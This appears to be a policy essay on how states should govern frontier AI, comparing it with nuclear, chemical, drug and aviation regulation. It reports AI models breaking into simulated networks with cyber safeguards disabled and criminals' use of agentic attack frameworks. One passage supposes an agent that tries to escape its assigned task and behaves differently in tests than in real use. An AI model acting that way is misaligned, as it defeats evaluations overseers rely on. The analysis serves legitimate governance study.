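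Hacking ability may not follow the average. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. The institute has since built harder simulations with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

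The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

Only those two models, both closed, had solved Zero Energy by December 2026. Astra came out in early September, so open-weight models were at least three months behind on this test, unless the institute had not yet tried the best of them. If the overall lag of three to eight months also holds for hacking, an open-weight model with this ability would appear between December 2026 and about May 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from year-old estimates, but a hospital planning its repairs has little other evidence to use.

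Eight months is enough time to fix many computers but not to pass most laws, so a government that starts drafting a law only after a dangerous ability appears will usually be too late. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services, entered Parliament in November 2025, and a year later the government was still promising to pass it.

Some attackers do not have to wait, because illegal resellers sell them unauthorised access to closed models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and attributed their low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". However, some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones, so stricter control of the leading models might also slow down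 the models that follow them.

### Whether to restrict open weights

In 2024, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of open-weight models, monitor them while keeping the ability to intervene, or leave them alone and perhaps promote them. The arguments in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* are still the main ones. Restrictions might make biological weapons harder to design and stop rival states from building on American models. But they would also hamper outside safety research, push investment abroad and achieve little if other countries went on publishing. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have held for computer code.

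NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, and too little evidence to rule out restrictions in the future. For each risk, it wanted officials to keep a set of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a list of possible responses. Officials would look at the abilities of closed models to see what open-weight models could soon do. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

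The choice depended on someone building that capacity. President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the study, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models for national advantage. The EU exempts open-source models from some of the AI Act's duties unless they pose systemic risk. Some people in Britain see open models as a way to gain influence. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd and quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggested Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open models and greatly expanding its data centres.

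There is more evidence of misuse now than in 2024. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models for their intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Criminals also combine models with attack frameworks, which run many AI agents at once to look for weaknesses. Security firms built these frameworks to test their clients' defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count by the company Infrawatch of 8,105 machines running them. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

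This shows that criminals use open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence for restricting them. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave attackers no abilities they could not otherwise get, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The models mostly make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A restriction would also come too late for the models already in circulation.

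The case for intervening is stronger for the next generation. An open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy would let anyone attempt what only two closed models have done. A government could require developers to test models before publishing the weights, and could delay publication if a model crosses a threshold set in advance. During the delay, the developer could still offer the model through its own servers. Anthony Barrett recommended a similar staged release to NTIA in 2024, in which developers would release the weights last. This would burden developers far less than a ban. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would not be bound by a delay ordered by the British or American government.

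Developers may also be able to make some models safer to publish. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model was much harder to teach the missing material later than models with ordinary safeguards, though it could still use such information when a user supplied it. The method would be harder to apply to hacking, because finding a flaw in a program requires much the same skill as writing a good program.

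### Ozone and farm run-off

Governments have dealt before with hazards that come from many sources, with very different results. In the 1980s people all over the world used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited each country's production and consumption of CFCs, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could therefore check factories and customs records instead of policing every refrigerator, which no state could have done.

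This worked partly because only a few chemical companies made CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market and was developing substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop production. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

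In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The scientists could detect the cheating because the gas shows up in air samples, but copies of an AI model cannot be detected this way.

Fertiliser washing off fields has been much harder to control. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 requires factories and sewage works that discharge waste through pipes to have permits, and their discharges have become much cleaner. Congress exempted most farm run-off, which reaches rivers from millions of fields, and has relied largely on voluntary programmes to reduce it. Nitrogen from farms along the Mississippi still creates a zone in the Gulf of Mexico every summer with too little oxygen for most fish. In 2001 officials set a target of shrinking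 the zone to 5,000 square kilometres by 2015, and later moved the date to 2035.

The fertiliser industry also has some large producers that a government could regulate. But farmers need fertiliser and have no easy substitute, so countries could not phase it out as they did CFCs. Denmark did better than the United States by limiting how much fertiliser each farm could use and requiring farmers to keep accounts of their use. It cut the nitrogen leaching from its farmland by roughly half, though this took about two decades and supervision of nearly every farm. Supervising everyone who runs an AI model at home in the same way would be far more intrusive.

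### Chips as a control point

Like CFCs, advanced chips come from very few producers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that this concentration makes computing power a good target for AI regulation. Large data centres are also easy to detect, and chip sellers can refuse customers.

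Limits on chips restrict the training of models much more than their use. Running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so the limits would hardly affect someone who has downloaded the model. Training also becomes more efficient over time, so a fixed limit on computing power would go out of date, as the legal thresholds do.

Chips also have no substitute, and hospitals, banks and universities all need them, so a treaty could not phase them out. It could, however, require owners of very large clusters to report what they train. Governments would then know which companies to inspect. The requirement would also make it harder for newcomers to join the leaders, which would keep the number of frontier developers closer to three than to twenty. But it would protect the existing leaders from competition, a serious drawback when they already hold so much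 of the expertise.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries good reasons to join, because members could trade and poorer ones received money. American controls on chips aim to hold China back and offer it no similar agreement to join. An arrangement closer to the protocol would allow chip sales to any country that opened its largest data centres to inspection. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced such a plan.

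### Preparing for failure

Even if nobody can fully control who has a dangerous ability, a government can still reduce the damage. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they think restricting access becomes harder as AI spreads. Adaptation can make harmful use less likely, stop it from causing damage, or limit the consequences of damage already done. To adapt to attacks on a benefits office, for example, a government could prosecute hackers, repair the office's software, and keep backups and another way to pay claimants.

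Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating process of identifying a risk, choosing responses and carrying them out. They apply it to election manipulation, cyberattacks and people handing over too many decisions to AI. The approach suits a duty of conduct because outsiders can check whether a ministry has assessed a risk, made a plan and practised it, whatever the outcome.

Hospitals and taxpayers usually pay for adaptation, while the developer whose model made it necessary may pay nothing. Some dangers are also much easier to adapt to than others. A repaired program resists both human and AI attackers, but stockpiled masks and better ventilation can only slow a new virus. Even in cybersecurity, David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Bernardi and colleagues therefore propose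 adaptation as a complement to control. Delaying a model's spread is far more useful to a country that uses the time to make repairs.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions tested Britain's readiness in November 2026. The department detected the intrusion on the evening of Thursday 26 November, took a range of services offline as a precaution, and confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate. It had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal information, and it continued to pay pensions and benefits as normal (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

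Burnham told MPs that staff had followed a well-rehearsed plan. The department put 600 extra people on its telephone helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. A department can prepare for any attacker by keeping payments separate enough to continue while its websites are down and by having staff ready to answer the phones. Claimants still lost their online services for at least several days. On 3 December the department was still restoring them and had not estimated the cost, according to the minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). It was early to expect a figure, but without one the government will struggle to judge how much to spend on preventing the next attack.

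How much AI contributed is unclear. Burnham said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said he was confirming it. Downing Street kept to the more cautious wording. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The difference matters a great deal for deciding whether controls on models could have prevented the attack.

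Burnham ordered an investigation, an outside expert review of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as hospitals, energy and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and extend the rules to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. But 10 Downing Street promised only an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should be covered. If the government holds water companies to a legal standard, it should have a good reason for exempting the office that pays pensions.

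### Faster repairs and older systems

The government had begun preparing before the attack. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes two pilots in which officials used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The government also began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies its existing plans cover, and said it would look at how organisations should report near misses. The Budget has since added £500 million to test frontier AI, fund AI-powered defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

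The NCSC wants organisations to know which of their systems face the internet, disconnect those that don't need to, and deal with vulnerabilities within hours. It also suggests planting fake credentials where legitimate users would not look, so that an attacker who tries them sets off an alarm. Current attack frameworks make detection easier because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity, although future ones may not.

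Repairing software within hours is risky too, because a hurried update can break the system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises boards to accept more short outages from rapid repairs and less risk from unsupported internet-facing systems. Few managers like to plan for outages, and a small council may have nobody who can install an update overnight. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that Britain had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades.

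Australia has ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find configurations that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews. The order followed the Medicare breach, which also affected other federal and state data repositories. The stocktake is a sensible start, but it will finish about six months after ministers learned of the breach, with repairs still to begin. Australia's Cyber Security Centre advises identifying every internet-facing service daily. If open-weight models are only three to eight months behind the leading models, the stocktake may take up most of that time.

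Ministers have also asked individuals to prepare. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". This protects people who can do it, at little cost, if one bank goes down. It doesn't help a pensioner waiting for a payment from a government department, and people with little money or no internet access will find the advice hardest to follow.

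### States that host no leading developer

New Zealand has no frontier developer to inspect. Its cyber agency tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to plan for detecting them, responding and recovering their data (NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*). These measures don't need any foreign company's agreement. Defence is therefore the largest part of a small state's duty, and the state still has that duty in full because the people at risk are its own.

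Small states can also set conditions for access to their markets. Australia's planned law would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there. A company might withdraw from a small market to avoid such rules, but complying would cost it little extra if Australia's requirements resembled European or Californian ones. The law would not cover a foreign developer that only posts its model's weights online. Australia would then have to rely on its own defences and, where the developer's home state has been careless, on a complaint under the duty of due diligence.

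Few countries could afford to build a testing institute as capable as Britain's. The rest could take up Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise. They would depend on its judgement and on whatever access developers give it, but they would learn about a dangerous ability in time to warn their hospitals.

A few countries have leverage without a leading developer of their own. The Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML export its most advanced machines to China, and Taiwan could attach conditions to the chips that TSMC makes. Both depend heavily on American security support, and neither could easily use its leverage against Washington's wishes.

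## How states regulate older hazardous industries

Countries without a leading AI developer still have chemical plants, pharmacies and airports, and their governments have spent decades making private companies manage those hazards. Usually, the company handles safety day to day, and the state is responsible for making sure it does. In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency says that the "prime responsibility" for safety must rest with whoever runs the activity, while regulating safety is a national responsibility.

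### Nuclear power

Almost every country with nuclear power has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires each member to ban running a nuclear power station without a licence (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). The state's duty therefore begins before there is any danger to the public. The plant's safety must be assessed before construction and again before it starts up, and the regulator must review both assessments. The first permission to operate depends on tests showing that the finished plant matches its design. Staff must also rehearse the emergency plans before a new reactor goes above low power.

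In practice, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant has to prove that it is safe. In Britain the company writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is acceptably safe. If the regulator isn't convinced, it can refuse permission without showing that the plant is dangerous. Once the reactor is running, inspectors check that it complies with its licence, which the regulator can change, suspend or revoke. In the United States the regulator keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

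The treaty also requires each government to ensure that the licence holder meets its responsibility, so a minister could not defend herself after an accident by saying that safety was the licence holder's job.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. In the United States, one commission did both jobs until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan joined the convention but left its safety agency inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for about six. TEPCO asked for more studies, did not build a higher wall, and gave the regulator the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 metres flooded the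 emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government, and in 2012 Japan created an independent regulator.

Japan's laws provided for licensing, inspectors and a responsible operator, but they were not enough. The American testing centre for AI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business, and the centre has no licence it can revoke.

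Self-regulation has worked fairly well among American nuclear companies. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers to inspect its members' plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, but stresses that federal regulators provided an important check. The companies also had good reasons to be frank with one another, because most sold electricity in separate regions, so admitting a mistake did not lose them customers, and each knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI developers may share the fear of an industry-wide shutdown, but they compete for the same customers, and no regulator with comparable powers backs the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

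### Chemical plants

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very poisonous by-product. The authorities began evacuating people only after more than two weeks, partly because the company took days to confirm what had escaped. In December 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed several thousand people. Most people living nearby did not know what the plant stored or what to do in a leak.

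European governments adopted a common law on hazardous plants in 1982 and tightened it after Bhopal. The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III. It applies to sites that hold more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance, and the duties increase at a second, higher quantity. The limits for chlorine are 10 and 25 tonnes. Methyl isocyanate has a single limit of 150 kilograms, and the tank at Bhopal held well over 200 times that amount.

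A substance also counts if it could foreseeably form when a process goes out of control. This covers the dioxin at Seveso, which was an unintended by-product. The rule is a useful model for AI because developers can't always predict what abilities training will produce.

Every covered operator must tell the authorities which dangerous substances it holds, write an accident prevention policy, and be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. Upper-level operators must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, while the authorities plan for the area outside. People who could be affected must receive clear safety information at least every five years without having to ask for it. Inspectors visit upper-level sites every year and the others every three years, unless the authorities have an inspection programme based on how hazardous each site is.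 A government must close a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient, and it may close one whose operator fails to file the required documents. Operators can appeal a closure.

In 1986 the US Congress gave communities a right to know about dangerous chemicals nearby. In 1990 it gave plant owners a general duty to identify hazards and maintain a safe facility, which applies even to extremely hazardous substances that regulators have not listed. A similar duty for AI would also cover unlisted dangerous abilities.

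The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) reports how the directive worked from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites. Inspectors visited 65 per cent of the upper-level sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. Nine countries closed a total of 67 sites. About a fifth of the emergency plans had not been tested for more than three years, and governments mostly blamed the pandemic for this.

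The figures do not establish the Commission's claim that the directive contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare, because they include no comparison with similar plants outside the system. The accident figures are also inconsistent. The Commission gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, which seems to include near misses, but its own count of 62 in four years averages 15 or 16 a year and omits accidents still under investigation. The closures are better evidence, since they show that inspectors use their strongest power.

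### Medicines

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured elixir. The company had tested the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts. Selling an untested medicine was legal, and officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

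Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, according to the position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). Few of them were American, because one FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept rejecting the company's evidence as incomplete. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for explicit approval and required them to prove in controlled trials that a drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA can stop a trial, inspect a factory, refuse or withdraw approval, and have illegal products seized.

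President Trump's June 2026 order on AI is weaker than even the 1938 law, because officials have no power to object when their early access to a model ends.

From 1964, drug companies in Britain voluntarily agreed not to market a new medicine without clearance from a committee of experts, and they largely kept to the agreement. Parliament still passed a licensing law in 1968, which took effect in 1971. The voluntary scheme protected patients while officials gained experience. This precedent would be a fair defence of today's voluntary AI testing if a law were to follow.

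Under the 1962 law, expert panels reviewed the drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 the agency had finished reviewing about 3,400 products and found that more than 1,000 did not work as claimed. Doctors had prescribed these drugs for years, so neither professional judgement nor competition had revealed the problem.

Requiring proof before sale can also delay useful drugs or keep them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year. Other economists replied that the decline had begun earlier. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while they waited for treatments. The agency now approves some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, provided the company continues its trials.

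Medicines regulators, too, approve products without the complete knowledge that Druzin and colleagues would demand for AI. They weigh known benefits against known risks, and doctors have long used drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Trials can't rule out rare harms either. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A trial of 3,000 people in which nobody suffers the harm is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 injuries among a million users. This is why companies must keep reporting side effects after approval.

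### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Aviation industry leaders asked for regulation and supported the first American law regulating aviation in 1926 because they thought flying would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration.

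A manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner until it has proved to the FAA that the design meets the safety rules. Each aircraft, airline and pilot then needs separate approval. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type, or ground them all. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* credits regulation and international safety protocols with contributing to a more than thousandfold improvement in flight safety. Better engines, radar and simulators also contributed, and nobody can separate the effects exactly.

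The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it authorises manufacturers' own employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The *Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of AI, is therefore only partly right that aviation "rejects manufacturer self-attestation". In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year, so delegation is hard to avoid. The manufacturer's employees also often know the aircraft best, but they have a conflict of interest because their employer pays them and wants the certificate.

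Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that the software could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing also got permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

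In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to force the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The agency had reminded pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

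The FAA made two mistakes. Before the first crash, the officials who needed to know that MCAS had been made stronger were unaware of it, and a more careful agency would have insisted on a new assessment when the design changed. After the crash, the FAA knew about the danger and judged that a warning was enough for the time being. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf. It also limited the FAA's ability to delegate checks on critical features until the agency has examined the assumptions behind them.

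AI developers often make this kind of change. A firm may give a testing institute one version of a model in May and release another in June, after more training or with new tools attached. The test results would then have much the same weakness as the 0.6-degree assessment, unless the firm has to report significant changes and the institute can repeat its tests.

### The industries and AI side by side

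| | Nuclear power | Chemical plants | Medicines | Aviation | General-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of operators | Dozens of companies with about 400 reactors | 11,059 sites in the EU | Thousands of manufacturers | Two makers of most large airliners, hundreds of airlines | A handful of leading developers, unknown numbers of people running copies |
| Can inspectors measure the hazard? | Yes, by radiation, temperature and pressure | Largely, by tonnes held | Partly, through trials and later reports | Largely, through component tests and accident rates | Poorly, because results depend on the testers' methods |
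| Is the harm local? | Mostly regional, sometimes across borders | Mostly around the site | Confined mainly to patients | Confined mainly to the aircraft | No, an attack can reach any connected computer |
| Can others copy the product? | Only by building a plant | Only by building a plant | Yes, with a factory and the formula | Only with a huge industry | Open-weight models at almost no cost, closed ones if someone steals the weights |
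| Point of control | The plant's licence | The site | Approval for sale, then prescription | Certificates for the design, aircraft, airline and pilot | Training chips, release and the developer's servers |

The number of operators does not by itself explain much about whether states can supervise an industry, because European inspectors supervise more than 11,000 chemical sites. They can do this because each site has an address, whereas in AI only the large data centres have one.

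Measurement may be the most serious difference between AI and older hazardous industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical trials and aviation but acknowledges that AI abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine or aviation. A tonne of chlorine is equally poisonous whoever owns it, but the amount of computation used in training, which lawmakers have treated as AI's equivalent of tonnage, is a much weaker indicator of how dangerous a model is.

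Aviation also has an agreed limit on risk, usually about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and argues that the public should decide it rather than engineers or companies. Setting a number would not be enough without a way to show that a system meets it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate the rate from tests of individual parts and assumptions about the crew, such as Boeing's assumption for MCAS that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. This method does not yet work for large AI models, because nobody can break one down into parts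 with known failure rates.

Testing an AI model has one advantage over testing a drug, because a developer can repeat the test cheaply and without endangering anyone. If an agent tries to escape from its assigned task once in every 10,000 runs, a test of 3,000 runs would miss this about 74 per cent of the time, yet the agent would do it about 100 times in a million real runs. Increasing the test to 30,000 runs lowers the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. But these figures hold only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and models, unlike drugs, do not always do so.

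### The argument by analogy

People who want governments to regulate AI often rely on these industries. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The state must manage the hazards of industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, medicines and aviation.
2. General-purpose AI resembles those industries in the relevant ways.
3. The state must therefore manage the hazards of general-purpose AI.

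#### Whether the state must manage the older hazards

The fact that states regulate these industries does not prove that they have a duty to. For nuclear power the duty is clear, at least for members of the treaty, and Seveso III binds EU governments. Human rights judgments such as *Öneryıldız* support a duty for dangerous activities in general. A duty to regulate medicines is more open to dispute. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to abolish the FDA, since patients choose their medicines and doctors advise them. Few people would make the same argument about a reactor, because its neighbours never agreed to the risk. The analogy, like the moral argument, therefore supports a duty to third parties more strongly than a duty to customers.

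Comparing AI with different industries can also reverse the conclusion. Governments have mostly let people publish ordinary software without a licence, so a comparison with web browsers suggests that the state should stay out. But regulators do certify software that controls something dangerous, including medical device software and flight-control software such as MCAS. Software is therefore not exempt from regulation, though these examples could equally support the view of Wang and colleagues that lawmakers should regulate particular uses and not the general model.

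#### Which resemblances are relevant

A similarity between AI and older hazardous industries is relevant if it helps explain why the state has a duty in the older cases. Three facts support the moral argument for that duty, and they apply to AI about as well as they do to a chemical plant. The state bans private force, people cannot detect or avoid the hazard themselves, and companies do not pay all the costs they impose. A hospital patient is no better able to inspect an AI model than the residents of Bhopal were to inspect a storage tank, and an AI developer, like most plant owners, could not pay for a very large disaster.

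The analogy between these industries and AI is weakest on whether the state can reduce the hazard at an acceptable cost. Inspectors can reduce the hazard at a chemical site because it stays in one place, where they can measure the danger and close the site if necessary. Regulators have some of this control over a closed model, but almost none over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Intentional misuse is another difference. Safety rules for reactors and airliners are mainly meant to prevent accidents, and separate security rules deal with terrorists and thieves. An AI regulator would need both kinds of rules from the start.

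The regulation of older industries therefore supports the claim that governments have a duty, but it is much weaker evidence that licensing would fulfil that duty for every kind of model.

#### The nuclear analogy in AI research

Researchers have debated the comparison with nuclear technology most thoroughly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the first years of the atomic age, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to unite governments.

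Most of these objections concern bombs or proposals for an international agency like the IAEA. They apply less to a comparison with the regulation of nuclear power stations, which are civilian and, in many countries, privately owned. The speed of change in AI and the disagreement about its risks still weaken that comparison, because a safety case depends on knowing what could go wrong.

Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the analogy for purposes that don't require a close likeness. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't show that anyone has a duty to adopt those proposals, because the argument for a duty depends on a close likeness.

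The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic in the review. Several recommend requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below set thresholds, as nuclear reactor operators do. Others propose that private auditors check a firm's management and security while a public body tests the most dangerous AI capabilities. This division fits the lesson of the 737 MAX, an airliner with a critical feature that the FAA lost track of.

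In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the most direct case for treating frontier AI like nuclear power. He points out that some steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Regulators could therefore concentrate on five to ten large companies that each train a frontier model only once or twice a year. He proposes requiring developers first to notify the government of large training runs, later to submit safety cases, and eventually to get approval both to train a model and to release it.

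Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the computing power that a frontier model needs, or if developers could spread training over many sites. Four months after he wrote, DeepSeek released R1, whose low reported training cost raised this doubt. The newest frontier models still need enormous data centres, so his argument remains plausible for them, though not for copies of older models.

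#### What carries over

The division of responsibility is the practice that applies best to general-purpose AI. A developer can have the prime responsibility for its model, as a reactor operator does for its plant, and a regulator can check the developer's work without doing it. Lessons from the 737 MAX and Fukushima are that the regulator should be independent of any office that promotes the industry, do the most important checks itself, and be told of significant changes. None of this requires a reliable measure of danger. Prompt notice to people at risk can also be applied to AI, though a developer can't directly notify everyone its model might affect. It could warn hospitals, banks and software companies about a new ability, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, so they could prepare on behalf of their patients and customers.

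Older laws also show how to deal with products already in use when the rules took effect. The nuclear treaty required members to review existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements and close those they could not bring up to standard, although they could consider their energy needs when timing the closures. The FDA reviewed old drugs over more than a decade. A new AI law could treat closed models already on the market the same way, but for open-weight models it could reach only the companies that host or sell them.

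The burden of proof is harder to transfer to AI, because the strict rule for reactors that the German court upheld in *Kalkar* could keep every frontier model off the market. Drug regulation offers a more workable version. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions on evidence proportionate to the illness, so a drug that is too dangerous for headaches may be acceptable for cancer. A regulator could similarly let a developer offer a model to hospitals and security firms while the evidence is still thin, and require more evidence before the model acts unsupervised on the open internet. But doctors and pharmacists help keep a medicine within its approved uses. For AI that job would fall to the developer, so the approach works only while the developer controls the weights.

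## How governments divide responsibility with AI firms

In most hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, the operator is now responsible for safety and the state checks its work. How to divide responsibility for general-purpose AI is still disputed. Some governments have accepted promises from companies, others require companies to publish their precautions, and the EU can order a company to withdraw a model. The more of the work a state does itself, the more expertise and legal power it needs.

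### Voluntary pledges

Under a pledge, the company decides what to promise and largely judges whether it has complied. The six companies in the White House accord of September 2026 promised internal controls and outside audits, and have since accepted deadlines, the first on 31 December. No statute backs the accord, and it carries no fine. A company that missed a deadline would mainly damage its reputation and perhaps lose the administration's goodwill.

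In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against a company that deceives the public, and breaking a published promise may count as deception. This gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept earlier promises to the Biden administration. On average, the companies scored about half marks, and most did much worse on protecting their model weights. Some may have kept promises without publishing proof, especially on security, where secrecy is often sensible, but the public could not tell them from companies that had done nothing.

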